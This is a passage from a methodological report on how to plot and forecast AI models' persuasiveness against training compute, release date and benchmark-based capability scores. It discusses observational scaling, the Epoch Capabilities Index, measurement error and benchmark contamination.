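The problem has grown since the persuasion experiments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of AI developers, reports that the average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the decline, because the researchers made several of the 100 indicators stricter and assessed some companies, including Alibaba and xAI, for the first time.

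Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the entire industry as opaque about training compute and notes that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model. This matters for persuasion research because the largest chat-tuned model in the experiments was a Llama 3 model, which Meta had disclosed details about. Outsiders can count a model's parameters once its weights are released, but the weights don't show how much text the developer trained it on.

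Outsiders can't assume that a newer model took more compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training. The tenfold saving is Epoch AI's rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

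These methods also make benchmark-based estimates of compute less reliable. Estimating GPT-5's compute from a curve fitted to older models would count the gain from reasoning training as extra pre-training, so the estimate would be too high. Epoch AI therefore doesn't use the benchmark method for reasoning models. Its list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives no compute figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI includes these eight because their performance and their developers' resources suggest that they exceed the threshold.

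The newest models on that list date from mid-2025, and there seem to be no published estimates for the closed models released in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference. A company's total capacity limits the training compute of any one model, but the company divides that capacity among many models, experiments and customers.

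Researchers could leave out every model without a compute estimate, but that would remove many of the leading models and over-represent developers that disclose more. It would also skew the sample towards older models, since disclosure has declined.

### Plotting models with uncertain compute

A plot can show uncertainty on both axes. GPT-4o's vertical interval in Study 1 spans about 1 point, and a horizontal bar from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ would span 0.7 orders of magnitude. Different symbols could distinguish disclosed figures from those based on hardware, benchmark scores or insiders' remarks. Readers could then see that the four GPT-4o points depend on the same benchmark-based estimate.

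Researchers can refit the line many times, each time drawing a plausible compute figure for every undisclosed model. Within each refit, they should use the same figure wherever a model appears, so that GPT-4o has the same compute in Study 1 and Study 2. The spread of the slopes shows how sensitive the result is to the compute figures. The average slope isn't a corrected estimate, because the published figures already contain errors and adding more random variation tends to flatten the line further.

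A measurement-error model can correct the slope by treating each AI model's true compute as unknown and estimating it together with the slope. Hackenburg and colleagues made a similar correction when they related persuasion to the number of factual claims an AI made, but they don't describe one for compute. A rough version of the correction for compute divides the slope and its interval by the share of the variance in estimated compute that reflects true differences between models.

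If the errors are as large as those in Epoch AI's benchmark check, that share is 76%, and the developer slope rises from 0.32 to about 0.4, with an interval from −1.5 to 2.4. If they are as large as those in the "Likely" category, the share is 53%, and the slope rises to about 0.6, with an interval from −2.2 to 3.5. The correction makes the slope somewhat steeper and much less certain. Researchers can't estimate the size of the errors from seven models, so they should report the corrected slope for several assumed sizes.

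## Release date

Every released model has a public release date, so a plot against time doesn't need the estimates that a compute axis requires. It can include the closed models of 2026, whose developers have disclosed almost nothing about their training. The slope is in points per year, which is convenient for forecasting. But the time axis combines everything that changed from one model to the next, so the plot can't show which change affected persuasiveness.

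### What changes between releases

The UK AI Security Institute attributes progress in general-purpose AI largely to better algorithms, more and better data, and more computing power. Developers also change their post-training and make product decisions, such as how long the replies are and which requests the model refuses. If a more efficient algorithm is worth as much as the compute it replaces, then

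points per year = 1.59 × (log₁₀ C + log₁₀ A) + P

C is the factor by which training compute grows each year, and A is the factor by which algorithms become more efficient. P is the contribution of everything else, and 1.59 is the overall slope from the conversation experiments. For example, fourfold growth in compute and a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency together add 1.7 points in a year. If the leading models gained 3 points that year, a plot against time would show only the total, even though 1.3 of those points came from post-training, product decisions or chance.

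A forecaster may not need to know how much each factor contributes, as long as the mix stays roughly the same. A forecast from release date can even stay accurate through some changes that would throw off a forecast from compute. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a forecast from compute alone would have predicted a less persuasive model, regardless of any gains from post-training. But the past trend doesn't show when one factor will stop contributing, for example because developers can't afford much larger training runs.

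Developers choose how readily a model refuses, and that choice can raise or lower its persuasion result. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tracks whether models agree to argue for things like committing a crime. Newer GPT and Claude models agreed less often, while newer Gemini models agreed more often. A model that moves people by 10 points when it argues, but refuses in three conversations out of ten, averages about 7 points. Its developer could change that average without making the arguments any better or worse.

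Models of very different sizes can also share a release date. Alibaba released Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-72B together in February 2024. With identical chat tuning, their persuasive effects were 1.2 and 6.3 points. A time trend therefore makes sense only for comparable models, such as the best one available at each date or successive models in one product line.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

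*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of pre-training performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. An earlier estimate put the improvement between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but they could account for less than 100-fold in small models. Most of the rest came from inventions that save more compute in larger models, mainly the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If they are right, the annual rate of algorithmic progress depends on the size of the model.

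The table converts these estimates to persuasion at 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Persuasion gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | under 1.5 times | under 0.3 points |
| Ho and colleagues, halving every 14 months | 1.8 times | 0.4 points |
| Ho and colleagues, halving every 8 months | 2.8 times | 0.7 points |
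| Amodei | 4 times | 1.0 points |
| Ho and colleagues, halving every 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.1 points |

Over three years, the spread makes the difference between a forecast of less than 1 point and one of more than 3. The estimates from Ho and from Gundlach cover only pre-training, so they leave out improvements in post-training. Progress may also come in jumps, like the tenfold reduction in required pre-training compute that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning training.

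### Two versions of GPT-4o

In Study 3 of the conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024 and 27 March 2025. They assumed the same pre-training compute for both, so the two versions have the same position on a compute axis but are almost eight months apart on a time axis. The earlier version had a persuasive effect of 8.62 points and the later one 11.76.

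The effects of 8.62 and 11.76 points differ by 3.14, but the paper's head-to-head comparison gives 3.50 because it covers a different set of conversations. The two effects are for the versions as OpenAI released them, each measured against the control group. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' supplement, the 3.50 covers all of the Study 3 conditions, including conversations where the researchers' reward model chose the replies. The control group isn't the cause of the discrepancy, because subtracting the same control average from both versions doesn't change the gap between them. If half of each version's conversations used the reward model, the gap in that half must have been about 3.9 points, since 3.50 is midway between 3.14 and 3.86.

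At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, the head-to-head difference is worth

10^(3.50 ÷ 1.59) ≈ 160

times as much compute. The simple difference, which is the better figure for the models as released, is worth about 94 times as much. Both numbers are very sensitive to the slope. Across the slope's 95% interval, from 1.07 to 2.13, the factor for 3.50 points runs from about 1,900 down to 44. A model with 160 times GPT-4o's estimated compute would also have 13 times that of Grok-3, the largest in the study. The conversion shows that the gap is large compared with the returns to scale. It doesn't mean that OpenAI's changes could replace that much compute for other purposes.

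Ordinary algorithmic progress would account for little of the gap. At the central rate from Ho and colleagues, almost eight months of progress would add about half a point. The March version was probably also trained on newer text than the August version. According to OpenAI's release notes, an update in January 2025 moved GPT-4o's training cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. But even twice the compute would add only about another half point.

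Post-training is therefore the most likely explanation, and the two versions did argue differently. The March version's lead was largest when it was prompted to use facts and evidence. With that prompt, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Its share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the August version's. OpenAI may have made the model more likely to make claims, whether true or false. Outsiders can't tell from the release dates, or otherwise, which change in training had this effect.

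### Which date to plot

"Release date" can refer to several different events.

- The announcement is when the developer presents the model. xAI announced Grok-3 on 17 February 2025.
- General access begins when ordinary users can talk to the model without an invitation or an experimental label. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and made it generally available in June.
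- API access lets outside programs call the model directly. For Grok-3 it began on 9 April 2025, seven weeks after the announcement.
- A dated version identifies one particular state of a model that the developer keeps updating under the same name, such as the GPT-4o of 6 August 2024.
- The training cutoff is the date of the latest text in the model's training data, usually months before release. A model with an early cutoff may not know about a recent policy it has to argue for.

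The date API access opens is the most useful one for questions about who can obtain a persuasive model, because a campaign needs API access to run thousands of automated conversations. For open-weight models, the equivalent is the day the developer publishes the weights. A plot of measured persuasiveness should use the release date of the specific model version that participants talked to.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses a different convention. Its time axes show each model's first release date, even though the institute tested later versions of some models released before 2025. The institute warns that this may understate the pace of improvement. Suppose a model scores 6 for persuasiveness when it is released in May 2024 and 8 after an update that November, and a new model scores 10 in May 2025. Persuasiveness has risen by 4 points in a year, but a plot that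 puts the updated version's score at May 2024 shows a rise of only 2. The report's persuasion chart avoids this problem because its horizontal axis is compute.

The choice of date can reverse a trend. Each row of the table shows an unweighted line through the four models in Study 3 (GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and the two versions of GPT-4o), and only the dates differ between rows.

| Dates used | Slope per year |
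|---|---|
| Dated versions of GPT-4o, announcements for the others | +3.6 points |
| The same, with Grok-3 at its API date | +2.7 points |
| Both versions of GPT-4o at its first release in May 2024 | −0.5 points |

Four models from two companies are far too few to estimate a trend, so none of these slopes is worth extrapolating.

### Successive Claude models in 2024

The best-known early evidence that persuasiveness has risen over time comes from Anthropic's comparison of generations of its own models. Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, asked people how much they agreed with a claim on a scale from 1 to 7, showed them an argument of about 250 words, and asked again. The 28 topics were relatively new policy questions, such as how to moderate online content, on which people were less likely to have fixed views.

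"Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models" divided its models into a compact class (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku) and a frontier class (Claude 1, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus). In both classes, each newer model was more persuasive than the one before it. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from human-written ones.

Comparing models within a class is sensible because it avoids comparing a new small model with an old large one, but the evidence for a trend is modest. If all five models had been equally persuasive, noise alone would have put both classes in order of release about one time in twelve. Anthropic hasn't published the models' sizes or training compute, so the ordering could reflect larger models, better post-training or both. The results also come from single messages and use a 7-point scale, so they can't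 extend the conversation experiments' trend back to 2023.

### AI against expert humans in 2026

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested newer models in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The first three experiments followed the design of the earlier conversation experiments, with ten UK policy positions, but participants chatted with either a human or an AI without being told which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

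The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, beating random members of the public by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, elite competitive debaters by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who talked to a canvasser.

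In one of the experiments, the researchers held the AI to the message length and typing speed of the debaters. Its messages shrank from 294 words to 55 and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, more than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. A developer that made its chatbot much terser could cause a similar drop without changing the model's name or release date.

The researchers used six models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's text reports pooled effects for AI and describes Opus 4.6 as the consistently best performer. The separate estimates are in a chart and the supplement. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, puts both Opus models first, followed by the other four. He lists those four by company, so his summary doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 beat the much older GPT-4o. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Opus models,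 but the paper's remark about Opus 4.6 supports his account.

### Is there a trend over time?

In the first two experiments of 2025–26, the average persuasive effect of AI was 13.9 points. The most persuasive released model in the earlier conversation experiments, the March 2025 GPT-4o, had an effect of 11.8 points. The difference of about 2 points, over less than a year, may not mean that AI became more persuasive.

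The change of prompt could explain the whole difference. The earlier figure is an average over eight persuasion strategies, whereas the newer experiments used only the information prompt, which had beaten a basic instruction to persuade by 2.3 points in the earlier experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the best combinations of model, prompt, personalisation and post-training, so models from early 2025 may already have exceeded the newer figure when set up to be as persuasive as possible.

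Study 3 also drew on 697 issues, while the newer experiments used ten that the elite debaters chose by vote, favoring those they expected to argue well. Conversations in the newer experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, compared with an average of 9 in the earlier ones. The control groups are a smaller concern, since Study 1's was similar.

Comparing models within the 2026 paper avoids most of these problems, but the older and newer models seem to have been tested in different experiments. The conversations in the first two experiments took place a median of ten months before a follow-up survey in September 2026, so most of them predate Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The results for Opus 4.6 on political attitudes must come mainly from the third experiment, which took place about five months before the follow-up.

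The pooled figures show no sign that the later models were more persuasive. Adding the third experiment lowers the AI's average effect from 13.9 to about 12.9 points (the elite debaters' 8.3 plus the AI's lead of 4.6). The drop may be noise, since Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the experiments, but a steady rise with release date should have raised the average.

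A sample of only leading models can describe the frontier, but it can't show whether a typical new model is more persuasive than a typical old one. Charts of the frontier over time often plot the best result so far, as the UK AI Security Institute's do, so the line can never fall. If researchers test ten equally persuasive models, and each estimate has a margin of error of 1 point, the highest estimate will be about 0.8 points too high on average. The best result therefore tends to rise as researchers test more models, even if the models haven't become more persuasive.

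The available results are therefore compatible with a rise in persuasiveness since early 2025, but they don't establish one. A better test would compare old and new models in the same experiment, with the same prompt and issues. ChatGPT-4o appears in both sets of experiments, but it could link them only if both used the same dated version, since two versions under that name differed by more than 3 points. An open-weight model would be a more dependable link, because researchers can keep its weights and run the same model years later, whereas companies withdraw their old closed models.

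## Benchmark scores and observational scaling

Anyone who can run a model can measure its benchmark score, so developers don't have to disclose anything. Benchmark scores can also distinguish between models released on the same day. But a single benchmark is a poor scale axis because it separates models only within a narrow range of capability. Weak models do little better than guessing on MMLU, and large models all score near the top on easier tests such as HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Researchers therefore combine several benchmarks into a capability score. In observational scaling, they use these scores to study how an outcome changes across existing models, without training a new series of models at different sizes.

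### How observational scaling works

Observational scaling comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Most model families have only three to five sizes, which is too few to fit a reliable curve. Pooling families on a compute axis doesn't solve this, because some developers get much more ability from the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues assumed that all models share a few underlying abilities and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

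1. Build a table of models by benchmarks. Theirs had 77 base models (models with pre-training only) from 21 families and eight benchmarks, covering knowledge, common sense, maths, programming, truthfulness and several languages. Less than 1% of the scores were missing, and the researchers estimated those from the rest of the table.

2. Reduce the eight scores to a few numbers by principal component analysis. This finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. In symbols,

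B(i, m) ≈ γᵢ · S(m)

where B(i, m) is model m's result on benchmark i, S(m) is the model's list of component scores, and γᵢ holds the benchmark's weights. As an invented example with two benchmarks and weights of 0.8 and 0.6, a model that scores 10 points above average on one and 5 above on the other gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 11 on that component.

3. Relate the components to training compute, with a separate line for each family f:

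S(m) ≈ θ_f × log C(m) + ν_f

Here C(m) is the model's training compute, and θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently the family converts compute into ability.

4. Relate the components to the outcome of interest, with one curve for all families:

σ⁻¹(E(m)) ≈ β · S(m) + α

E(m) is the model's error rate on the new task. The function σ⁻¹(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) maps a rate between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so that a straight line can describe it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that earlier work fitted the same S-shaped curve with scale, rather than abilities, as the input.

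The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the table, and the first three together for about 97%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, the second emphasises maths and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within model families with consistent training methods, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

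The last step doesn't use compute, so it can include closed models such as GPT-4. But the slope then no longer describes the effect of scale, because a capability score reflects everything a developer did to the model, including any post-training before the test.

### Tests on held-out models

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting the curve to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. Their usual cutoff was the training compute of Llama-2-7B, 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing. They calculated the components from the 47 alone so that the test models could not influence the fit.

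The researchers first tested tasks that earlier work had called emergent because small models fail at them and larger ones seem to succeed suddenly, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. For arithmetic, they cut the compute limit to a quarter and removed the maths benchmark GSM8K from the table because it overlaps with the tasks. Component scores predicted the stronger models' performance much more accurately than training compute or parameter count did. When the researchers varied the cutoff, component scores had the lower overall error in seven of eight set-ups.

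Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and later checked them on 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B. The forecasts were reasonable, although those for maths problems answered without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat inaccurate. Compute can also predict scores reasonably well, as it did on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, perhaps because averaging over many tasks cancels out some of the noise.

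The test most like a persuasion study used chat models, including closed ones, on tasks requiring many rounds of action. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted the results of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one such benchmark from much weaker models. When they held out a fifth of the models instead of a tenth, the predictions were somewhat too low. A computer scores all of these tasks, so the findings don't establish that the same benchmark results predict changes in people's attitudes.

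### Converting a score into compute

Component scores have no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues convert them into the compute that a reference family would need to do equally well. They first combine a model's components into one number for the task, P(m) = β · S(m) + α. Within the reference family, they fit a line

P = w × log₁₀(compute) + b

and then solve it for compute:

log₁₀(equivalent compute) = (P(m) − b) ÷ w

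The paper's reference family is Llama 2. The table applies the paper's GSM8K coefficients to its benchmark scores for five base models. The paper gives one set of coefficients for models that answer directly and another for models that reason step by step.

| Model | Compute used (FLOP) | Llama 2 equivalent, direct answers | Llama 2 equivalent, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 7.9 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²² |
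| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²² | 5.1 × 10²² |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.7 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ | 5.4 × 10²³ |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.0 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

The conversion nearly recovers Llama-2-7B's true compute, as it should for a model in the reference family. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, it gives up to 56 times the true compute. Microsoft trained Phi-2 partly on text written by other models, and Ruan and colleagues think the compute used to write that text explains why Phi-2 looks so efficient. Phi-2's own total leaves out that compute, just as a distilled model's total leaves out its teacher's.

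Equivalent compute also depends on the task. Qwen1.5-0.5B's equivalent compute is four times as high for step-by-step answers as for direct ones, because the benchmarks are weighted differently for the two tasks. Qwen1.5-72B was trained with 180 times as much compute as Qwen1.5-0.5B, but its equivalent compute for step-by-step answers is only 49 times as high. A slope between these two models would therefore be a third steeper against equivalent compute than against actual compute.

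Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute using a similar conversion from benchmark scores. Equivalent compute should therefore always be labelled when it shares an axis with disclosed compute.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs an almost complete table, and such tables are rare, because developers stop running old tests once every new model passes them. Epoch AI's alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose method Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. Anson Ho also led the 2024 study of algorithmic progress. The method gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts

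score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes that point.

In an invented example, an easy benchmark has difficulty 1.5, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have a slope of 3. A model with ability 2 should score 82% on the easy benchmark and 5% on the hard one. Another model that scores 50% on the hard benchmark must have an ability of 3, even if nobody has run it on the easy one. The two models share a scale because other models have been run on both benchmarks, which fixes the difference in difficulty.

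Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models do little to link the benchmarks to one another.

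The formula uses neither compute nor release date, so the researchers could then compare the abilities with both. Ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Within three Llama families, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units of ability on average, with family averages from 0.28 to 0.46.

These figures allow another conversion to equivalent compute. GPT-4.5 has an ability of 2.09, and GPT-5 in its high reasoning setting has 2.65. At the average rate, that gap corresponds to about 28 times as much compute, with estimates from individual families ranging from 16 to 106 times. The 28-fold figure describes how much more compute the older Llama methods would have needed for the same gain, not how much more OpenAI used, since GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

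The combined score also predicts some outcomes better than single benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

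### Incomplete tables and family differences

Several later papers address the weaknesses of these methods. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) notes that the tables used by Ruan and colleagues were nearly full, whereas 76.7% of the entries in its own table are missing. To apply observational scaling to this table, its researchers had to either fill in every missing score or keep only the eight most common benchmarks and fill in the gaps there. Their method, BenchPress, predicts any missing score from all the scores a model already has. They suggest this gives it an advantage over observational scaling, which ignores results outside its fixed set of benchmarks.

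BenchPress predicts missing scores rather than giving each model the single position that a scaling plot needs. A persuasion researcher could use it to complete a table of scores, but the analysis should treat the predicted scores as less certain than measured ones.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) instead extends the statistical model. It treats abilities as hidden quantities, adds hidden variables for differences between model families, and fits the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed scores most probable. It can also produce prediction intervals, which are valuable for persuasion research because researchers need to know how uncertain a model's position on the axis is.

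### Using a capability score in a persuasion study

The researchers should choose the score before they see any persuasion results. With 17 models, as in the conversation experiments, a correlation stronger than about 0.48 in either direction is statistically significant. If none of 38 benchmarks were related to persuasion, about two would pass that threshold by chance. A preregistration should therefore name the index, its version, the number of components and the treatment of missing scores. With so few models, a single score is safer than three components, because each component needs its own coefficient.

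There may be no public index that covers every model in a study. Dementaviciute and colleagues had this problem with their fifteen models, so they ran two benchmarks themselves: 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and all 541 prompts of IFEval, a test of following instructions. They put each model's two accuracy scores on a common scale and averaged them. This takes more work than looking up a published index, but every model gets the same tests.

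The score must also belong to the exact model that participants talked to. Epoch AI lists its scores by dated version and reasoning setting, for example 141.96 for the August 2025 GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning. The paper behind the index numbers its scores differently and uses a model's highest result when there are results under several test settings. If the participants' chatbot replied without long reasoning, a score from a high reasoning setting would place it too far right on the capability axis. The two versions of GPT-4o in Study 3 also need separate scores, or they will share one position on the capability axis, as they do on the compute axis.

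No public leaderboard has tested the versions of the models that Hackenburg and colleagues chat-tuned and showed to participants. Scores for the base models are available, and they suit a study of pre-training because every model received the same tuning. To predict persuasiveness from what a model can do in its final form, the researchers should benchmark the tuned versions.

Errors in capability scores flatten a slope, just as errors in compute do. On 300 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. The error bars that Ho and colleagues publish show how far an ability estimate can move before the fit becomes 5% worse. These aren't standard errors, so they can't go directly into a correction formula. Researchers can instead resample the benchmarks and their questions, recalculate every model's score,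 refit the persuasion line and apply a measurement-error correction, much as they would with uncertain compute figures. The score must exclude the persuasion results, for the same reason that Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K when they predicted maths.

The link from score to outcome needs to change as well. An S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 suits an error rate, but a persuasive effect can be negative, and σ⁻¹ is undefined below zero. A straight line is the simplest choice:

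persuasive effect = a + b × capability score

The attitude scale limits how large an effect can be. If the control group averages 50, no model can add more than 50 points. Most effects in the experiments are below 16 points, so this limit is unlikely to make the trend curve, but people's reluctance to change their minds could create a much lower ceiling. Researchers can test for a lower ceiling by also fitting a curve that estimates it and comparing that curve's predictions with the line's.

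Those predictions should be for whole model families that the fit hasn't used. If researchers leave out only Qwen1.5-14B, the fit still includes other models from its family, which share most of what is distinctive about Alibaba's training, so the prediction looks better than it would for a new developer. The conversation experiments are poorly suited to this test because their 17 models come from only four developers, and just one model is from xAI. The single-message experiment, with five open-weight families, is more suitable. The researchers should run the same test with compute or release date on the axis, and with random orderings of the models, which Dementaviciute and colleagues used to see how a meaningless score would perform.

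Ruan and colleagues also offer a way to decide which models are worth the cost of an experiment. For a subset M of the candidates, they calculate

Tr(SᵀS × (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹)

where S holds the component scores of all candidates, S_M holds those of the subset, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. A lower value means smaller expected errors when a line fitted to the subset predicts all the candidates. Twelve of the 47 models, chosen in this way, gave nearly the same curves as the full set, while random selections did much worse. A persuasion study would probably need more than twelve, because its estimates are much noisier than benchmark scores. The formula also assumes that the line is straight, so it can't guarantee enough models in the middle of the range to detect a bend.

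### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two developers have released five open-weight models, and researchers have given them identical chat tuning.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10²³ | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| A2 | 10²⁴ | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| A3 | 10²⁵ | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| B1 | 10²³ | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| B2 | 10²⁴ | 2.0 | 7.0 |

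The researchers first leave out family B and fit a line to family A:

persuasive effect = 6.0 + 3.17 × (score − 1.6)

This predicts 5.4 points for B1 and 7.3 for B2, with an average error of 0.25. A line through family A's compute predicts 4.1 and 6.0, with an average error of 1.25. The capability score predicts better here because family B gets more ability from the same compute and is correspondingly more persuasive. If B's extra ability had been only in mathematics and had not improved its arguments, compute would have predicted better.

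With all five models, the least-squares line is

persuasive effect = 1.2 + 3.0 × score

A closed model with a score of 2.5 should then have an effect of 8.7 points. Family A gains 0.6 units of capability per tenfold increase in compute, so its equivalent compute is

10^(23 + (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ 0.6) = 10^25.5 ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

In family B, the same score corresponds to only 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Converting the scores to family A's compute would give a slope of 1.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, but every data point would stay the same distance above or below the line, so the conversion would relabel the axis without adding evidence.

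If the closed model's score is uncertain by 0.2 either way, that alone makes its predicted effect uncertain by 0.6 points, and its equivalent compute in family A could be between 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Saturated, leaked and revised benchmarks

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that leading models reach the top and the test no longer separates them. Ability estimates become less reliable even before any model scores 100%, because small errors in a score distort them most where the S-shaped curve relating ability to score flattens. The same problem affects outsiders' estimates of compute from benchmark scores. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key make it worse, because they prevent even a perfect model from scoring 100%.

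Combining easy and hard benchmarks solves much of the problem. Ruan and colleagues found that their first component still separated models across at least five orders of magnitude of compute. But few models do well on the newest benchmarks yet, so Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. A persuasion study should check that each of its models has some scores well away from both the top and bottom of the scale.

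A model may also have seen the test questions during training. That raises its score without making it more persuasive, so its point on the plot moves right and the fitted line can flatten. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for this. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of it in benchmarks from 2024 onwards. They estimated models' abilities once from benchmarks whose results a major developer had reported and once from the other benchmarks. The first estimates were 0.12 units higher on average, about a fifth of what leading models gain in a year, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large.

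This is mildly reassuring, but an average over many models can hide a few with badly inflated scores. Researchers can guard against leaks by using benchmarks with private questions, or questions written after the model's training cutoff. They can also recalculate the score without the most widely published tests and see whether the persuasion slope changes.

Published indexes change too. The paper behind the ECI used 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's current documentation gives 41. Because the method estimates all models and benchmarks jointly, adding a benchmark can shift the scores of models that were never tested on it. The effect on broad trends seems modest. In 100 runs that each dropped benchmarks at random, Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain of leading models had a median of 0.54 units and mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64. Researchers should still save a dated copy of the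 index and take every score from it. If a later version gives a different slope, they can report both.

### Arbitrary units and several abilities

An ability of 2.65 is meaningful only relative to the scale's zero point and unit, which are arbitrary. Halving every ability and difficulty while doubling every slope gives exactly the same predicted scores, and so does adding 10 to every ability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. An estimate such as "three points of persuasion per unit" is therefore specific to the index used.

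The slope is easier to understand when the unit is the gap between two familiar models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 (high) are 1.05 units apart, so a researcher could report the persuasion gained per GPT-4-to-GPT-5 gap. Epoch AI also converts ECI values back into expected scores on individual benchmarks, which shows what a step along the axis involves. A researcher could also use equivalent compute, as long as they name the reference family.

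Equal steps in any of these units are not necessarily equal gains in ability. Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% in place of S-shaped curves. The two versions fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.868 for the lines and 0.864 for the curves), but they can space the same models differently. If persuasiveness seems to level off as capability rises, the spacing could be the cause. Researchers who report a levelling-off should check that it appears with both versions of the score.

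A single score also leaves out differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves recognising places in pictures, while Gemini models showed the reverse. They cite an Epoch AI analysis that found two main components in nearly the same data. The first was general ability. The second combined strong coding with weak vision and maths, and the analysis's author called it "Claudiness".

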